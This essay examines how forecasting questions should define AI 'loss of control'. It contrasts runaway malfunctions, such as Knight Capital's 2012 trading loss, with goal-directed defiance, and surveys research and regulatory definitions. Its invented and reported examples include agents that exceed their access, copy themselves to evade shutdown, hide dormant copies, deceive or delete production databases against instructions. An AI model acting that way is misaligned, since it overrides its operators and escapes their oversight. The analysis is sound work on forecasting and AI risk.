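# Malfunction or defiance: what should count as AI loss of control in forecasting questions

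## What are the two criteria, and why must a forecasting question choose between them?

A forecasting question asks about a future event and has a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer. Forecasters give a probability, such as a 12% chance of YES by the end of 2030. A person or body called the resolver later decides the answer, and that decision is called the resolution. Metaculus, an online platform with thousands of forecasters, publishes a median of their probabilities that gives more weight to recent ones, then scores each forecaster after the question is resolved.

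AI "loss of control" is a natural subject for forecasting questions because the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists it as one of four systemic risks to assess (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*). But the phrase covers two kinds of event that may have little in common. In one, an automated system does damage that its operators cannot halt in time, as a trading program did at the US broker Knight Capital in 2012. In the other, an AI system acts against its instructions because doing so serves a goal it is pursuing. Question writers have to specify which kind they mean, or that they mean both.

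### Who decides what an undefined phrase means

Only administrators can resolve a question on Metaculus. Besides YES and NO, they can rule it Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, or annul it when the facts are clear but the wording doesn't fit them. Nobody is scored on an ambiguous or annulled question. Metaculus compares the written rules to a legal contract, and its administrators follow the text whenever a reasonable reading settles the question. If two careful forecasters reasonably interpret the question differently, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own, and the pooled forecast will be of little use to anyone else. Suppose half the forecasters take "loss of control" to include any runaway program and say 60%, while the other half think only of a rebellious AI and say 5%. The median would be about a third, which matches neither group's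 estimate.

Even everyday words can cause this problem. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling a cultured animal product for under $100. Near the end of 2021, the meanings of "regularly sells" and "restaurant" were still unclear, and an arbiter had to settle the dispute and tighten the wording.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that published definitions of "loss of control" vary too much to yield a common one. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date", and adds that a chatbot getting round a guardrail is technically a case of it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control through AI far below superintelligence. If a forecasting question left the term undefined, one resolver could rule YES next week over a misbehaving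 chatbot while another waited for a catastrophe. Either resolver would be choosing the definition after the forecasts were in.

This problem has partial remedies. *Systematizing epistemics principles for resolving forecasts*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the view that a question's intent should guide the ruling when its wording is ambiguous. That helps if the writer recorded an intent on this point, but a writer who never noticed the choice had none to record. Metaculus sometimes names a Resolution Council, one or more people with authority to rule, for its most important questions. A council makes an Ambiguous ruling less likely, but it still has to choose a meaning, and forecasters then have to predict that choice as well as the events themselves.

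### Two rules and a grid

Runaway automation is an automated system doing unintended damage that its operators could not halt in time, whatever the cause. Under the **malfunction criterion**, runaway automation is enough for a YES. Goal-directed defiance is a system acting against its instructions because doing so serves a goal it is pursuing, and under the **defiance criterion**, only this is enough. Despite its name, the malfunction criterion also gives a YES when a defiant AI does damage that nobody can halt in time.

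Both rulings on an event therefore depend only on whether the operators could halt the system in time and whether the system was pursuing a goal against its instructions. The grid below gives an invented example of each combination. Two of the examples involve an agent, which is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, to complete a task.

| | No goal pursued against instructions | Goal pursued against instructions |
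|---|---|---|
| **Operators could halt it in time** | A warehouse program misreads a decimal point and orders 40,000 pallets; a clerk cancels the order before it ships. *Malfunction criterion: NO. Defiance criterion: NO.* | An agent under orders to leave payroll alone grants itself payroll access to finish a report sooner; an engineer cuts it off before it changes anything. *Malfunction criterion: NO. Defiance criterion: YES.* |
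| **Operators could not halt it in time** | A water utility's dosing program relies on a broken sensor and overdoses the supply with chlorine before the night shift can shut it off. *Malfunction criterion: YES. Defiance criterion: NO.* | An agent under orders to shut down at midnight copies itself to outside servers to finish its task, and the copies wreck a supplier's database before staff can find them. *Malfunction criterion: YES. Defiance criterion: YES.* |

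The two criteria give the same result for the cancelled pallets and the agent that copied itself, but different results for the chlorine and payroll cases. More evidence would not resolve the difference, because two resolvers who knew every fact about the water plant would still rule differently if each used a different criterion.

A question writer may well add a damage threshold, the least harm, in deaths or money, that an event must cause to count. If "in time" means before the harm reaches that threshold, then an agent that staff halt in time has done too little harm to count, so the payroll case is a NO under both criteria. Every YES under the defiance criterion would then also be a YES under the malfunction criterion, but not the reverse. If the defiance criterion has no threshold, the two overlap, but each also counts events that the other excludes.

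The defiance criterion is also harder to write down than the malfunction criterion. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a check that they credit to Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting: if you handed the question to a clairvoyant, could they tell you definitively whether the event had satisfied the criteria? The guidelines give "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that struggles to pass, because it is unclear how anyone would define an AI's goal or tell one type of goal from another. They suggest asking several specific, testable questions instead. The phrase "could not halt in time" in the malfunction criterion is also somewhat vague, but a clairvoyant could mostly resolve it by knowing when events happened and who could reach the off switch.

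The easier rule has a different problem, which is that it doesn't match a headline about AI escaping human control. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* includes a check that the headline makes no stronger or weaker claim than the rules beneath it, and this headline makes a much stronger claim than a rule that a chlorine accident can satisfy.

### Disobeying, escaping the off switch, having a goal

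When people talk about machines "going rogue", they tend to conflate three things that can each occur without the others: disobeying an instruction, becoming impossible for the operators to stop, and having a goal.

It takes little for a machine to have a goal. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour purposeful when an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. A clock fails this test because its movement heads towards no final condition, even though its makers had a purpose. A gun also fails, since people can fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism passes, but it isn't disobeying anyone, because it is doing what the crew launched it to do.

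A machine can have a goal and still malfunction. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine whose purpose is to run into a moving light. If it badly overshoots, it overcorrects, and its swings grow until it misses the light. The machine has a goal throughout but is badly built. A question that required only "goal-directed" behavior would count its failure as loss of control. Rosenblueth and colleagues also admitted that the phrase "may be interpreted" in their definition was so vague that it left the definition "operationally largely meaningless", but they kept the concept because they found it useful. That is reasonable in a philosophy of science paper, but such a vague definition is much less useful to a resolver with a deadline.

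Disobedience does not require a goal. In the ordinary sense of the word, a lift disobeys when it carries on past the floor its passenger chose, and so does a program that fails to stop on command because of a typo in its code. A system can also have a goal and disobey without being defiant. If a delivery robot keeps rolling towards its address after a stop signal because its radio has died, the dead radio caused the disobedience, not the goal. Goal-directed defiance requires that the system disobey because of its goal, and that causal link is the hardest part of the definition to establish from outside.

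Whether a machine can be stopped depends as much on its operators as on the machine itself, including how soon they notice a problem, who has the authority to act, and where the switch is. A bullet in flight can't be stopped, though it has no goal and no orders to disobey. Conversely, an AI system with the wrong goals may still be entirely stoppable. Uuk and colleagues describe this in terms of misalignment, a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and those its developers or users intended. They write that a perfectly aligned system will stay controllable, but that an unaligned one might too, given sufficient safety measures. They also accept that an AI could be out of control while merely unpredictable and not goal-directed, although they exclude such cases from their study.

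### Both worries in Wiener's 1960 article

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had co-written the torpedo paper, set out both worries in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener argued against the popular belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. Among other evidence, he cited checkers programs that could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and training. He granted that people may in principle be able to work out what such a machine is doing, but said that this may take them longer than the machine takes to finish its task, in which case their criticism comes too late to be of use.

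Wiener compared the danger to locomotor ataxia. A patient with this disease may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he gets no report of where his limbs are. Operators may likewise have a working off switch but lack the information to use it: "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory with a program for maximum productivity. The owner could go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

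The owner could have shut the factory on any day of those six months if he had known. Whether he "could not halt it in time", as the malfunction criterion is worded, depends on whether ignorance counts as inability. In his comparison, Wiener treats ignorance as just as disabling as being unable to act. A question writer who agrees with him should state in the rules that ignorance counts.

The factory also illustrates the other worry, since the program was running as designed and the design was wrong. Wiener explained this worry through folk tales and stories. The sorcerer's apprentice makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns. In W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation for his son's death in the factory machinery. The magic in these tales grants exactly what was asked for, and Wiener expected machines to do the same. He imagined a machine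 that learned to fight a nuclear war from war games. If the rules for victory did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener connected the two worries by warning that if people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

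A machine with the wrong purpose can be misaligned without disobeying anyone. The broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" causes harm by doing what the boy told it to do. A catastrophe caused by this kind of literal obedience resolves NO under the defiance criterion, but YES under the malfunction criterion if nobody could stop it in time. Some readers will find that NO hard to accept. A question writer who wants to count such cases has to replace "against its instructions" with something like "against what its users intended", and the resolver then has to find out what they intended.

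Wiener came closer to describing defiance in a short passage on slavery. He wrote that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves had often dominated the actions of their Roman masters, and thought machines were coming closer to dominance as they grew more capable.

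The American computer scientist Arthur Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified, and it puts out only what people put in, "barring of course, an infrequent case of malfunctioning". In draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) endorsed Wiener's view from the early 1950s that the dangers of machines come from human stupidity and shortcomings, not from any independent will, but called Wiener's later attitude an "almost paranoid obsession".

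Suppose Wiener and Samuel sat on a Resolution Council and had to rule on the agent that copied itself to outside servers. Under the malfunction criterion, they would only need to agree that it did unintended damage and that nobody could stop it in time. Samuel could never vote YES under the defiance criterion, because he believed a machine has no intentions apart from its programmer's.

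## Would Knight Capital's 2012 trading loss count?

Knight Capital's loss on 1 August 2012 is a good real case to put before a resolver, because investigators later worked out almost exactly what happened. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

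### From an unused function to 4 million trades

Knight handled about ten per cent of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. Its router SMARS split "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. The router had once used a function called Power Peg. A counter tracked how many shares of a parent order had been traded, and Power Peg stopped sending child orders once the parent order was filled.

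Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. The move disabled Power Peg's check on filled orders, but nobody noticed because Knight didn't retest Power Peg and was no longer running it.

Seven years later, the New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new programme for retail orders, and Knight wrote code so that its customers could take part. The new code reused a flag, a yes/no setting on an order, that used to switch on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. It began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

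At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about a router error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were full, but the router never received that information. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had a net short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own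 and would have to buy them back.

Senior staff saw positions growing as soon as the market opened. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the flow of orders. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. During the search, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This spread the problem, because Power Peg was still on those servers and incoming orders now activated it there too.

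The SEC put the eventual loss at more than $460 million and fined Knight $12 million for breaking a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access. Early reports gave the loss as $440 million, the estimate that Knight Capital (2012) announced on 2 August after trading out of the positions. Its third-quarter results in October reported a total of $461.1 million, made up of $457.6 million in trading losses and $3.5 million in professional fees. A forecasting question with a damage threshold of $450 million would have seemed to resolve NO in August and YES in October, so question writers should say whether later revisions count.

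### Was the router an AI system?

A question about AI loss of control must establish that the system was an AI before either criterion applies. It could use the revised definition that member countries of the OECD (2024), an intergovernmental economic organisation, approved in November 2023, or the very similar one in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act. Both describe a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments.

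Knight's router meets most of this description. It ran on computers, sent orders without a person approving each one, and moved share prices. It didn't learn while in use, but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) don't require this. However, the definition also requires that a system "infers", and *Recital 12* of the Act excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The guidelines apply this exclusion to software that follows fixed, human-written rules, and even to a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with a formula its programmers wrote. Power Peg was much simpler than that chess program. If a question adopts the EU definition, the Knight case resolves NO under both criteria, however large the loss.

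The guidelines offer limited support for a YES. They count early expert systems, in which programmers encoded specialists' knowledge and the software drew conclusions from it, but the SEC's findings describe nothing like that kind of reasoning. They also list search and optimisation among the methods that can make a program an AI system. Knight's router split orders according to how many shares were available to trade, and a lawyer might call that optimisation. The guidelines aren't binding, however, and they leave the final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice.

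NO is still the better reading under the OECD definition alone, but the case is closer because that definition has no sentence excluding human-written rules. A generous resolver could hold that a program infers how to generate an output when it reads an order and determines what to send where, but nearly all software would then count as AI.

Question writers who want events like Knight's loss to count can avoid this dispute by writing "automated system" instead of "AI system". They should then also change the headline, since few readers would expect a question about AI to resolve YES because of forgotten code from 2003.

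### Was the damage large enough?

Nobody died and the loss was below $1 billion, so a question with a threshold in deaths or of $1 billion would resolve NO. Knight's $460 million loss would meet a $100 million threshold if it counts as damage, but much of that money went to other traders. The Japan Times' *When speed kills* (2012) describes how other firms' programs detected the errors and began trading against Knight. The SEC found that some participants got worse prices than they would have otherwise and others got better ones. A question about "economic damage" therefore needs to specify whether a transfer from one firm to another counts. Otherwise, the resolver can't tell from the $460 million figure whether the event met the threshold.

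The size of the loss also depended on people outside Knight. According to The Trade (2012), a trading industry magazine, the exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six. If it had cancelled most of the trades, the same software fault would have cost Knight much less.

Lowering the threshold would count events that few people have heard of. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test, and one of its desks mistakenly kept using the test data to generate quotes on Monday morning. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. A $5 million threshold would count this loss as well as the one in 2012, while a $100 million threshold would count only the 2012 loss.

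### Could staff have halted it in time?

If a question covers any automated system and sets the threshold at $100 million of losses to anyone, Knight's loss meets both conditions. The next test is whether it meets the malfunction criterion.

The damage was clearly unintended, even though the software ran exactly as its code specified. Lawrence Pingree, an analyst at Gartner, said afterwards that "Computers do what they're told" (quoted in Davey 2017, *The Financial World of AI*). Knight's programmers had written instructions whose combined effect none of them wanted.

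It is harder to decide whether staff could have halted the trading, and popular accounts conflict. Paul Scharre, in his book *Army of None*, wrote that the developers had neglected to install a kill switch and that "There was no way to stop it", according to a summary by AI and Faith. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a retelling based partly on second-hand accounts from insiders, says somebody flipped a kill switch at 10:15. The SEC's findings suggest something in between. Knight had no procedure for halting the router when the router itself behaved abnormally, and its technology staff lacked clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

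The staff evidently had the power to stop the trading, because they eventually did, but at first they didn't know which system to stop. They were in much the same position as Wiener's patient with locomotor ataxia. Knight meets the malfunction criterion if ignorance counts as inability, but not if the off switch has to be missing or broken. Cutting off all of Knight's trading at 9:31 would have worked without any diagnosis, but it would have meant shutting down a firm that handled a tenth of US share trading before anyone knew how serious the fault was.

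The answer also depends on whether staff's time to respond is counted from the opening bell or from the first error email. Popper (2012), in the *New York Times*, put the cost at about $10 million a minute. At that average rate, staff had about ten minutes from the opening bell before the loss reached $100 million, though Knight couldn't know its true loss until it had sold the positions. The first error email arrived almost an hour and a half before the market opened, and the SEC considered the emails a potential opportunity to find and fix the fault.

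A resolver could apply "could not halt in time" to what Knight's staff could have done with what they knew, and rule YES, or to what a well-run firm could have done with those emails, and probably rule NO. The first standard is better because most accidents look preventable once investigators have found the ignored warning, so the second would exclude nearly all of them. The rules should specify which standard applies.

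### Did it disobey anyone?

Knight's customers asked for a limited number of shares, and the router traded far more. The router disobeyed in the everyday sense, but it meets the defiance criterion only if it traded the extra shares to pursue a goal.

Power Peg originally had a goal in the modest sense that Rosenblueth and colleagues described in 1943. It worked towards a final condition, a filled order, and used feedback from the counter to stop when it got there. After Knight moved the counter, Power Peg became more like the clock in their paper, which runs without working towards any final condition. It overtraded because it had lost its only goal, so the answer under the defiance criterion is a clear NO.

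Some press coverage might have suggested otherwise. Davidson, in *Knight Capital losses spur focus on algo risk management*, blamed a "rogue algorithm" and asked how firms could keep machines under control. The Japan Times wrote of "an algorithm run amok", though it called the cause a software glitch in the same sentence. Popper called it a "computer glitch", and the Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging* used "technology malfunction". Knight itself called it a "technology issue". Nobody was claiming that the software had its own aims, and "rogue" was a vivid word for a program that did a lot of damage quickly. But if a question resolves YES when credible media report that a system "went rogue", a resolver could cite this coverage.

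Writers on AI risk have mostly used Knight as a warning about speed. Davey described the case in an article on AI in finance for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. He wrote that the algorithm had activated Knight's testing software, but the SEC found that the cause was a discontinued function. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper on how developers of advanced AI should respond to incidents, cites the "trading software glitch" as evidence that automated systems can fail faster than people can react. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a paper on trading agents built from language models, calls Knight "a robustness failure with no attacker" and attributes the loss to a deployment error.

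*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also treats Knight as a deployment failure, and recommends checking every server, removing dead code, handling alerts properly and rolling back automatically. Automatic rollback might not have helped. Knight's own rollback, which removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, set off Power Peg on all seven. An automatic rollback would have done the same unless it also stopped orders from arriving with the reused flag.

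*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) comes closest to treating Knight as an AI incident, and tries to estimate the probability of failure from its loss. It assumes that the loss equals the probability of a software failure, times a score of 0.9 for how automated the system was, times a maximum exposure of $500 million. Knight lost $440 million, so the probability comes out at about 0.98 per deployment. Forecasters shouldn't use this number as a base rate, because the calculation treats the loss from one bad day as the average loss over many deployments. It would give 98% even if such a failure happened once in ten thousand deployments.

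### The same morning with a learned model

If Knight had replaced Power Peg with a trading model that learned from data, and everything else about the morning had been the same, the system might have counted as an AI. The EU guidelines count systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score, but they don't count every use of machine learning. For example, they exclude a satellite system that predicts network traffic and allocates bandwidth accordingly. A router that only predicted where shares were available and allocated orders accordingly would be similar. So suppose the model was a full trading strategy trained by reinforcement learning, which would very likely qualify.

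If the model overtraded for the same reason as Power Peg, because it received no signal that the orders had been filled, the question resolves YES under the malfunction criterion and still resolves NO under the defiance criterion. The model would have had a goal, but the missing signal would have caused the excess trades, as with the delivery robot's dead radio.

A learned model could also have made those trades for reasons that Power Peg couldn't. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan whom Davey interviewed, worries that trading systems will learn to manipulate markets without anyone asking them to. One such tactic, which his team had reproduced in laboratory models, is to move the price by placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes work by Dou on speculators trained by reinforcement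 learning. When many traders were chasing price trends, these speculators settled on strategies that created bubbles and then exploited them.

Harmful strategies like these are not necessarily defiant. A model told only to make money is following its instructions when it inflates a bubble. Knight's imaginary model would meet the defiance criterion only if it had been told to stop when an order was filled, received the signal that it was filled, and kept trading because that earned a higher score.

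The table compares the possibilities, assuming that the question has a $100 million threshold, counts Knight's own loss and treats ignorance as inability.

| What did the trading | AI system under the EU definition? | Malfunction criterion | Defiance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Peg, as in 2012 | No | NO if the question requires an AI; YES if it covers any automated system | NO |
| A learned model that never receives the signal that orders are full | Very likely | YES | NO |
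| A learned model that receives the signal and trades on for a higher score, with no instruction to stop | Very likely | YES | NO |
| A learned model that receives the signal and trades on for a higher score, despite an instruction to stop | Very likely | YES | YES |

The exchange's records could be identical in all four cases, showing the same 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Investigators explained the real event by tracing Power Peg's behaviour to a counter that Knight had moved in 2005. They could not find a learned model's reasons for continuing to trade by reading its code, and under the defiance criterion those reasons determine whether the event counts.

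## Where do researchers and laws draw the line?

Most published definitions of AI loss of control depend on whether people could still direct or stop the system, how much harm it did, or how hard it was to recover. Someone could apply them to Knight's imaginary trading model without finding out why it kept trading. A few researchers also require the system to work against the people overseeing it, but they tend to put that requirement in the text around the definition, where someone copying the definition will miss it.

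### Control as staying within limits

Safety engineers use a general account of control for factories and aircraft, and *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. A controller, which may be a person or a machine, sends commands to a process and receives reports from sensors. The controller must keep the process within limits called safety constraints, and it loses control when the process goes outside them.

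A controller can fail by leaving out a necessary command, giving an unnecessary one, giving a command at the wrong time, or continuing it for the wrong length of time. Knight's staff made at least two of these mistakes when they left the router connected and removed the new code from the servers that were working correctly.

In this account, a machine's goals are one possible cause of loss of control, not part of the definition. Barrett and colleagues describe an AI whose goals differ from those its designer intended, and which obeys the kill switch only when doing so doesn't interfere with its own goals. They also list causes that don't involve the AI's goals, such as missing regulation and overseers who process information more slowly than the system. They stress that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it to and still create a hazard.

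The engineering definition is broader than the malfunction criterion because it doesn't require damage. A hazard is a state that can lead to harm, so a process that leaves its safety constraints and returns before anyone is hurt still meets the definition. A question writer who borrows this definition needs to add that damage must occur.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, use the same family of methods to study coding agents inside AI companies. They define loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI's changes to the company's code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment processes in time to prevent serious harm to the organisation or society. Ordinary bugs and security failures count only if they contribute to that state.

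This definition is close to the malfunction criterion and makes "in time" more precise, but it is broader because it adds "audit" and "reverse". Suppose engineers stop a coding agent within a minute but can't work out which of its 9,000 edits are safe to keep. If the bad edits could still cause serious harm, the engineers have lost control under this definition, even though they stopped the agent.

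Carlucci and colleagues also looked for who has the authority to intervene. They described a typical AI company using published safety frameworks, legislation and other public sources. Their description included a named role that could expand a deployment, but no equivalent role that could shrink one, and no named holder of the authority to pause. They caution that companies may have assigned these roles without saying so publicly. A resolver would need to know whether a company has done so, because a working shutdown mechanism is of little use if nobody on duty is allowed to use it.

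*Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals", where the goals are people's rather than a machine's. Its example is a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he can't cook, even though he had plenty of influence over his crops. By the same reasoning, people could lose control if an AI disrupted the food supply, even if the AI gained none itself. Control is also relative to a particular person or group, so Knight's managers could lose control of their trading while the stock exchange kept control of its market.

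This definition is a sensible way to think about what people stand to lose, but it would make a poor resolution rule. The paper states that the potential for loss of control, as it defines the term, has existed for a long time, so a question that used this definition without a damage threshold could resolve YES on the day it opened.

### Apollo Research's three grades

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, grades events by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt. That includes stopping the AI from doing more harm and stopping the harmful process it has started. In the chlorine example, poisoned water could remain in the pipes after staff switched off the dosing program.

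The mildest grade, Deviation, covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are relatively easy to contain. Stix and colleagues do not count it as loss of control. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

They arrived at these grades by reviewing 130 works on future AI. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, and 12 of these were concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. Eight of the 12 fell under Bounded loss of control. The other four all ended in extinction and fell under Strict. Since none fell under Deviation, they inferred that the term "loss of control" doesn't cover smaller events. That inference is weak, because people who write scenarios about future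 AI have little reason to describe minor mishaps in detail.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion. They adjusted for inflation a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which used it to decide whether a cyberattack on data was a national-level event. The same assessment used a $100 million threshold for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An AI accident as costly as Knight's would be a Deviation under the $1.4 billion threshold, but would easily exceed the $100 million one.

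Stix and colleagues' graph also doesn't measure persistence separately. They used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, reasoning that longer disasters tend to cost more. The graph therefore can't represent an event like Knight's, which cost a great deal but lasted 45 minutes. They list such mismatches as a subject for future research. The mismatches matter for the malfunction criterion, which depends on both the size of the loss and whether operators could stop the system.

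Stix and colleagues say that loss of control can result from misalignment or from a pure malfunction, which is a failure to work as intended that involves no misalignment. They give the example of users who asked GPT-2 and GPT-3 models about a certain rare string of letters and got an explanation of the word "distribute". They argue that even if researchers solved alignment, pure malfunctions would still happen occasionally, and nobody could prove in advance that one wouldn't be catastrophic. Once society has given sufficiently capable AI systems enough access to cause a disaster, they think one will very probably happen eventually. This argument is of little use to forecasters because it gives no timeframe, but it explains why Stix and colleagues include both causes.

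Their position amounts to the malfunction criterion with a very high damage threshold. They classify two real incidents as Deviations. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database after being explicitly told not to change anything. In the other, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Either incident could resolve a question YES under a defiance criterion with no damage threshold, if the agent disobeyed because of a goal it was pursuing.

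### One sentence with two meanings

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues had pointed out that this left it unclear whether the definition covered cases where recovery was possible but extremely costly. The 2026 definition includes those cases.

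That sentence doesn't require the AI to have a goal, so a runaway program could satisfy it if recovery were costly enough. But the surrounding text is much more restrictive. It requires three factors: sufficient capabilities, a deployment environment that gives the AI the opportunity, and a "harmful propensity", meaning a tendency to use those capabilities in ways that lead to loss of control. The chlorine program has no such tendency, and the report covers failures of that kind in a separate section on reliability. It also sets aside "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop overseeing it.

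Even on this stricter reading, loss of control doesn't require the AI to disobey. The report says someone might design or instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that restricting AI is wrong. An AI that carried out such an instruction could meet the report's definition but would not meet the defiance criterion.

The report describes misalignment as the more common concern, but describes it in two ways. The summary refers to misaligned systems that "have goals" that conflict with people's intentions. The main text refers only to a tendency towards behaviour that conflicts with those intentions, and gives the example of a chatbot that threatened a user when nobody had intended it to. It is much easier to establish that a chatbot tends to make threats than that it has a goal, so a forecasting question that uses the word "misaligned" should specify which description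 applies.

According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the report's 2026 edition still places loss of control under "Risks from malfunctions", next to fabricated information and faulty code. Stix and colleagues cited the equivalent heading in the 2025 edition when they included pure malfunctions among their causes. The heading is weak support for that decision, because the 2026 edition also separates loss of control from ordinary reliability failures.

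*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the report's one-sentence definition word for word but applies it to a wider range of events. Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial loss of control, in which an AI intentionally tries to undermine human control, from accidental loss of control, which has systemic or structural causes. His accidental examples include groups of AI systems that interact too fast for people to intervene and a society that becomes too dependent on AI to switch it off. The report calls this dependence passive and excludes it. A question writer who used the shared definition would still have to specify which scope applied.

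Gruetzemacher distinguishes the two kinds of incident because he thinks they need different responses. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers set up in advance, like the halts that stop trading when a market falls too fast. Breaking the connection between the systems should end the problem. But an adversarial AI may adapt to the response. It might hide dormant copies of itself on other devices and restart when responders become less vigilant, so he recommends gradually escalating measures, which at the extreme could include shutting down power grids. He accepts that some incidents will be a mixture of both.

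None of his accidental examples involves a single faulty program. A chlorine overdose caused by one broken sensor has no obvious systemic cause, so it might not fit either of his categories, however much harm it did. A question on runaway automation that used his framework would need a broader accidental category.

### A definition and its warning signs

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes a state in which an AI has diverged so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unintended outcomes. A program with no goals could qualify, as it could under the malfunction criterion.

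They then list seven indicators that such a state may be approaching:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned
- manipulation of vulnerable users or human operators
- deception, or systematically giving people false beliefs
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing an objective nobody intended
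- drift, a gradual loss of alignment after deployment.

Most of these are signs of an AI with aims of its own. The chlorine program could poison a city without showing any of them first. The institute's five warning levels have the same bias, because the first four depend mainly on how often and where these indicators appear. The fifth refers to a fundamental failure of control mechanisms and to large-scale harm, which the program could cause directly.

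The mismatch is understandable in a warning system, since intelligence analysts can only watch for signs that come before an event. But if a forecasting question took its headline from the definition and its resolution rules from the indicators, the headline would be about people losing control, while the question could resolve YES because an AI deceived somebody in a laboratory.

### What the official texts cover

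The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control as the risk that people will become unable to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Such risks "may emerge" from misalignment, deception, resistance to goal modification and power-seeking, among other sources. The word "may" makes these examples rather than conditions, so an ordinary software fault that prevented operators from shutting down a model would meet the definition even without deception or a misaligned goal.

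Because the Code's definition uses the word "or", being unable to "reliably direct" a system is enough to meet it. The payroll agent's operators couldn't do that, even though an engineer cut it off in time. Read literally, the Code covers both runaway automation and defiance, provided that the system is a general-purpose AI model.

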